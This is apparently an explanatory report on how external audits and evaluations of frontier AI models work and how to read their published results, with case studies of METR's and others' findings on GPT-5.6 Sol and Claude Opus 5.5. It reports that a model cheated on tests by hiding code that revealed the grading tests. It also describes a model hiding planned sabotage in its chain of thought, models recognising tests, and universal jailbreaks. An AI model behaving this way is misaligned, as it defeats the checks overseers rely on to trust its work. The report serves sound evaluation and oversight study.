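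Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Their names are easy to confuse with those of the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe only what an evaluator receives.

| Level | Length | What the auditor typically gets | Feasible when proposed, in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions; chain of thought; raw model outputs; classifiers on or off; written statements and some interviews | Yes |
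| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Grey-box access to important systems; samples of training logs; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; interviews across the company | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any area of concern | No |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and management | No |

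AAL-1 is the recommended starting point for frontier AI, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the leading companies. At these two levels, an auditor can find honest mistakes but may well miss deliberate deception. AAL-4 is meant to rule out serious deception.

The higher levels cover the whole company because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the developer. For example, an auditor might confirm that the public chatbot is well protected while staff use a more capable internal model with wider permissions and weaker monitoring. The finding can also go out of date when the developer adds a tool or loosens a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and each audit to lapse when those conditions change.

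The paper's rules on independence include disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that keep developers from seeking out a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain work if developers adopted these levels. But the paper also says that nobody can yet deliver the top two levels, an admission that would be less likely if it were written to sell their services.

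METR's arrangement with Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2. It may continue for years, but METR's staff are not allowed to examine model architecture, which an AAL-3 auditor could.

### Applying the rules to a five-day evaluation

Suppose a developer that has signed the EU Code is about to release its most capable model in Europe. It pays an evaluator to measure the model's hacking ability and gives the evaluator five working days with a near-final version that still has its safeguards. The model scores higher than its predecessor on quick hacking benchmarks, so the developer can't use the first exception.

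| Rule | Does the arrangement breach it? |
|---|---|
| EU Code, time | Probably |
| EU Code, access | Probably, if a version with fewer safeguards exists |
| EU Code, near-final version | Probably not, unless the model changes materially before release |
| EU Code, payment | Unclear without the evaluator's accounts |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, unless the developer's own framework promised more |
| California and Connecticut laws | No |
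| FRONTIER AI Act and White House accord | No, since neither is binding |
| AEF-1, access | Probably, for a test of ability |
| AAL-1 | It falls short, but no law requires this level |

The developer could argue that 20 business days is only an example and that the evaluator was using tests it had already built. This is a reasonable argument, but the Code also requires outside evaluations to use state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what a relevant attacker could do. In the worked schedule, a team with five days had no time for elicitation. The developer would therefore have to show that the evaluator had done enough elicitation in five days, for example by preparing its harness on a very similar model. Otherwise the evaluation would not meet the elicitation requirement, even if 20 days is not treated as a minimum.

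The safeguards cause a separate problem, because refusals can hide the ability the evaluator is trying to measure. If the developer has a helpful-only version of the model, it would struggle to explain why giving the evaluator that version wasn't appropriate.

The Code doesn't expressly require outsiders to test the exact version that goes on sale, and it lets developers reuse earlier results that are still appropriate. A developer could reuse results after a small change to the model's tone, but after another month of training on computer code it would probably need to reassess the hacking risk before release.

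The payment is the hardest point to judge, because the Code forbids financial dependence but gives no threshold. A fee of $302,000, the total in the worked budget, would be about 3 per cent of the annual income of an evaluator that earns $10 million. It would be about 76 per cent for an evaluator that earns $400,000, which would be hard to call financially independent. Between these extremes, the two sides could reasonably disagree. A contract that let the developer rewrite the conclusions would breach the Code whatever the fee. It is less clear whether giving the developer a right to approve publication would breach it, since the evaluator could reach its conclusions freely but be unable to publish them.

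In Illinois, the five-day test would matter only through the yearly audit. The law requires a large developer to publish and implement a framework that covers third-party evaluations. If the developer had promised evaluators 20 business days in its framework, an auditor could report that it had broken its promise, but the auditor would have little to check if the developer had promised only "appropriate external testing". This gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, so evaluators should read each framework when it comes out and object to unenforceable wording.

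The developer could have avoided most of these problems and kept its launch date by giving the evaluators an earlier helpful-only checkpoint for the first 15 business days and the near-final version for the last five.

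## Judging a published evaluation

Most people who rely on an external evaluation took no part in it and can't see the transcripts. They have to judge it from the evaluator's report, the developer's system card and perhaps a news story. The evaluator's report is the best place to start, because a developer's summary can leave out important limits. The table lists eight questions to ask, in order.

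| Question | Where to look | If the answer is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which version did the evaluator test? | The evaluator's description of its access; the system card's section on external testing | Assume an earlier version, and don't apply results about safeguards or behaviour to the released model |
| 2. What access did it have? | The list of what the developer provided | Assume it could only query a version with the usual safeguards, so a low score may reflect refusals |
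| 3. How long did it have? | The same list, or the dates of first access and of the report | Assume it had no time for careful elicitation, and treat a low score as a minimum |
| 4. What were its budget and harness? | The methods section or an appendix | Don't compare the score with another evaluator's |
| 5. Who paid? | A note on independence; the evaluator's funding page | Assume the developer may have paid, and give less weight to judgements that the figures don't settle |
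| 6. Who approved the text? | A note on independence, often in a footnote | If the model was unreleased, assume the developer could edit or block the report |
| 7. What did anyone remove? | Marked gaps; a statement about redactions | Don't treat silence on a subject as good news |
| 8. What did the evaluator say it couldn't conclude? | The limitations section; footnotes | Trust the whole report less, since every evaluation has limits |

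If an evaluation leaves any of the first four questions unanswered, that should lower confidence in a reassuring result more than in an alarming one, because a genuine problem still counts however little time or money the evaluator had to find it.

Readers shouldn't average the answers, because one bad answer can outweigh seven good ones. For example, a month of well-funded, independent testing is weak evidence about the model on sale if the evaluators tested a different version.

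A model's name may not identify the version. In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, while users of its coding tool Codex kept the July version under the same name. OpenAI tells the two apart by month in its system card. An evaluator's report on "GPT-5.6 Sol" therefore needs to include the version's date.

The fourth and eighth questions have a basis in official advice. *Best Practice*, by the member governments of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, asks evaluators to record each change they make to their prompts and how it affected the results. It also asks them to define what they are measuring and acknowledge what they have left out. A reader can check whether the conclusion is broader than that definition. It doesn't cover how to interpret the results.

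A reader with a decision to make can also ask the evaluator about questions the published evaluation leaves unanswered. If the evaluator says its contract forbids it from answering, the reader still learns something about who controls the text.

### METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR published its report on 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI launched the limited preview of the model. The table applies the eight questions to the report.

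| Question | Answer | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | Raises it, but only for the model as it was in June |
| Access | Queries, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk | Raises it, although METR lists no access to the model's internals |
| Time | Not given | Lowers it for any upper limit on the model's abilities |
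| Budget and harness | No budget; METR names its own ReAct harness | Lowers it for comparisons with other evaluators' scores |
| Payment | Not given, but METR's policy is to take no money from AI companies | Little effect |
| Approval | OpenAI's communications and legal teams | Lowers it for judgements that favour OpenAI |
| Removals | METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone because of the review; it doesn't list smaller ones | Lowers it slightly |
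| Limits | METR had no robust measurement of ability and did not focus on alignment | Raises it for the conclusions METR did draw |

METR doesn't explain "railfree", but the word suggests a version without some of the safeguards. ReAct is a simple type of harness in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.

METR worked under what it calls a standard non-disclosure agreement. METR and OpenAI had the same informal understanding about the review as for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR again warned that OpenAI could legally block some conclusions about risk. METR could freely publish anything based only on already public facts.

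The involvement of OpenAI's communications team matters because such a team usually looks after a company's reputation, while lawyers and engineers can identify trade secrets. OpenAI did approve a report that its model cheated more than any other model METR had tested in the same way, so the review didn't block all bad news.

### Why the three estimates differ

METR considers a model to be cheating if it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark its work.

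The time horizon was about 11.3 hours when cheating was counted as failure, which is METR's normal method. It was about 71 hours when the attempts that involved cheating were left out, and more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes.

eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that even the highest estimate would not show that GPT-5.6 Sol could reliably do 270 hours of human work, since a model fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon.

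A simplified example shows how much the scoring rule can matter. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures), the time horizon is 20 hours multiplied by the model's odds on these tasks.

| Treatment of cheating | Successes and failures | Time horizon |
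|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 3 and 7 | 20 × 3/7, or about 9 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 3 and 3 | 20 × 3/3, or 20 hours |
| Count it as success | 7 and 3 | 20 × 7/3, or about 47 hours |

The same ten attempts give estimates that differ by a factor of more than five. METR's highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of about 24.

METR's 270-hour estimate counts the model's cheating as success and is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The 71-hour estimate leaves out the cheating, but this makes it so uncertain that the upper end of its range is more than five years of full-time work.

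The 11.3-hour estimate is the most useful for comparison with other models because it follows METR's usual method, but it is imprecise. It may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Undetected cheating would make the estimate too high.

### What caused the difficulties

The measurement problem arose because the model cheated on tests that had faults it could exploit, and because METR had too few very long tasks to measure such a capable model well. The arrangement with OpenAI did not cause the problem.

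Later work supports this explanation. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. They evaluated public models, which an evaluator can test without a developer's deadline.

The arrangement limited what METR could conclude about risk. METR had no reliable measurement of its own, so it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. This judgement is reasonable, but it depends partly on figures from the company that made the model.

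METR also relied on OpenAI for reports of misconduct during internal use, which it could not have collected by testing the model from outside.

Readers can be confident that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tasks, because METR saw the cheating directly and OpenAI had little reason to want it published. The conclusion about automated research deserves less confidence. METR's report is little help in judging whether the model is well aligned, because METR focused on its abilities.

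### Comparing OpenAI's summary with METR's report

OpenAI summarised METR's findings in its *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on 9 July 2026. It linked to METR's post as the "full report", although METR lists the post as a summary in its *Updates*.

| Subject | METR's post | OpenAI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Three estimates, none of them robust | Not robust, with no figures |
| Amount of cheating | More than any public model METR had tested with its ReAct harness | "Unusually high" |
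| Possible causes of cheating | The model's own tendencies, the prompts and the wording of tasks | Better instruction following and training for persistence |
| Basis for the conclusion about automated research | Other benchmark scores and the long-term trend | Other test results and OpenAI's incident reports |
| Future models | They may learn to evade detection | Not mentioned |
| Independence | A non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's approval | Not mentioned |

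The summary is accurate on the main point, that METR didn't trust its measurement, but it omits that the estimates ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours. METR had published the figures 13 days earlier, so OpenAI didn't need to keep them confidential.

OpenAI also mixed its own explanation of the cheating into its summary. It introduced the explanation with "we believe", so a careful reader can tell that it is OpenAI's opinion. "Improved instruction following" is an odd explanation for behaviour that includes using methods the task forbids. OpenAI's other suggestion, that the model had become too persistent, is more convincing.

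The summary also presents the evidence about automated research differently from METR's post. METR discussed OpenAI's incident reports in relation to misconduct and monitoring, not as evidence that the model's abilities were limited.

Not every omission helped OpenAI, which also left out METR's judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy, and METR's praise for the company's monitoring. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* credited OpenAI with disclosing, elsewhere in the system card, that the model misbehaved more often than its predecessor. OpenAI may have wanted to keep the passage short, but it could have included the three estimates in one sentence.

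A comparison like this is useful only if the evaluator wrote its text separately. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) drafted a summary, let Anthropic review and edit it, and approved the final version for the system card. METR then published that text on its own website. The two published texts therefore agree, but a reader would need METR's first draft to tell whether Anthropic softened anything.

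### "No evidence of danger" and "evidence of safety"

An evaluation that finds no sign of danger is evidence of safety only if it would probably have found the danger had it been there, because a useless test can also find nothing.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model would sabotage safety research, and an evaluator tests it and reports finding no sabotage. How far the reader should lower that estimate depends on how often the test would catch such a model, which the reported result alone does not show. Assuming the test has no false positives, the probability falls to about 2 per cent if the test would catch the model nine times out of ten (0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8)), but only to about 18 per cent if it would catch the model one time in ten.

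Evaluators can estimate how much a test would miss by trying it on models with a known fault. A reader should look for such a check, or at least for signs that the test missed something. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6, it noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment hadn't caught, which suggested there might be more. METR also feared that the results were weaker because the model recognised tests. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, though "not negligible".

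In the GPT-5.6 Sol system card, OpenAI describes external test results of different strength. Apollo found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the earlier models it was compared with. This comparison gives little information about how risky those earlier models were. The possibility of an alignment test was mentioned in 16 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples, compared with 43 per cent for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised them without mentioning it.

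Apollo's test for sandbagging provides somewhat better evidence of safety. Apollo gave the model a reason and an opportunity to answer questions wrongly, and its accuracy did not fall, at least in that setting.

The UK AI Security Institute looked for sabotage of safety research and found no confirmed case when the model worked normally. It then placed the model in situations where sabotage had already begun. The model actively continued the sabotage in about 1 per cent of runs. In 76 per cent of those runs, it planned the sabotage in its chain of thought without telling the user. An evaluator that read only the model's messages to users could have missed most of these cases.

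The institute concluded that it had "initial evidence against" a strong tendency towards explicit, targeted sabotage. This wording is good because it specifies the behaviour and the strength of the evidence. The institute added that it had tested a limited range of scenarios and that the model sometimes recognised the tests.

Transformer warns that when evaluators find no evidence of catastrophic misalignment, it is becoming impossible to tell whether they have been fooled by "a really good liar". This is a serious problem for tests that examine only a model's actions. The institute's results give some reason for optimism, because monitors that read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning remained effective, while those that saw only its actions were much less reliable.

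Claims that faults have been fixed need the same care. OpenAI said it had fixed every problem that four private testing organisations found in GPT-5.6's safeguards. But the institute had found universal jailbreaks in the cyber safeguards in every round of its own testing, often within hours, as it had with GPT-5.5. OpenAI worked to fix those too, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

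### Rewriting an overstated claim

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) states that external evaluators, including METR and the company Frontier Design, tested the model before release. In the next sentence, Anthropic favorably describes the model's results on its own alignment test. Both sentences can be true, but a hurried reader could easily think that METR had confirmed the alignment results.

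A news report then made the claim stronger. According to the safety passage in Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model*, Anthropic highlighted that the model "has been tested thoroughly", including by METR and Frontier Design.

METR called its evaluation preliminary. It tested the model's capabilities on five tasks and had access to the model over 10 business days. It wanted to know whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research, or would do so with the new model. It did not try to establish whether the model had particular alignment properties or whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies.

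Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is more careful than Business Today. It says external testing produced findings "consistent with" the company's view that the model is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers. That may be accurate, but findings can be consistent with a conclusion without being strong evidence for it.

An accurate version of the news report's claim about METR would be:

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR carried out a preliminary evaluation of whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at the company. METR had access to the model for 10 business days. It did not assess the model's alignment, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

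A writer who also wanted to cite Frontier Design would first have to find out what it tested. The new version is longer, but readers can no longer mistake a study of research ability for a general safety check.

Alarming claims can need the same correction. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model had the highest cheating rate ever recorded among all publicly tested models. METR compared only public models that it had tested with its ReAct harness, and counted only the cheating it detected. It would be accurate to say that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.
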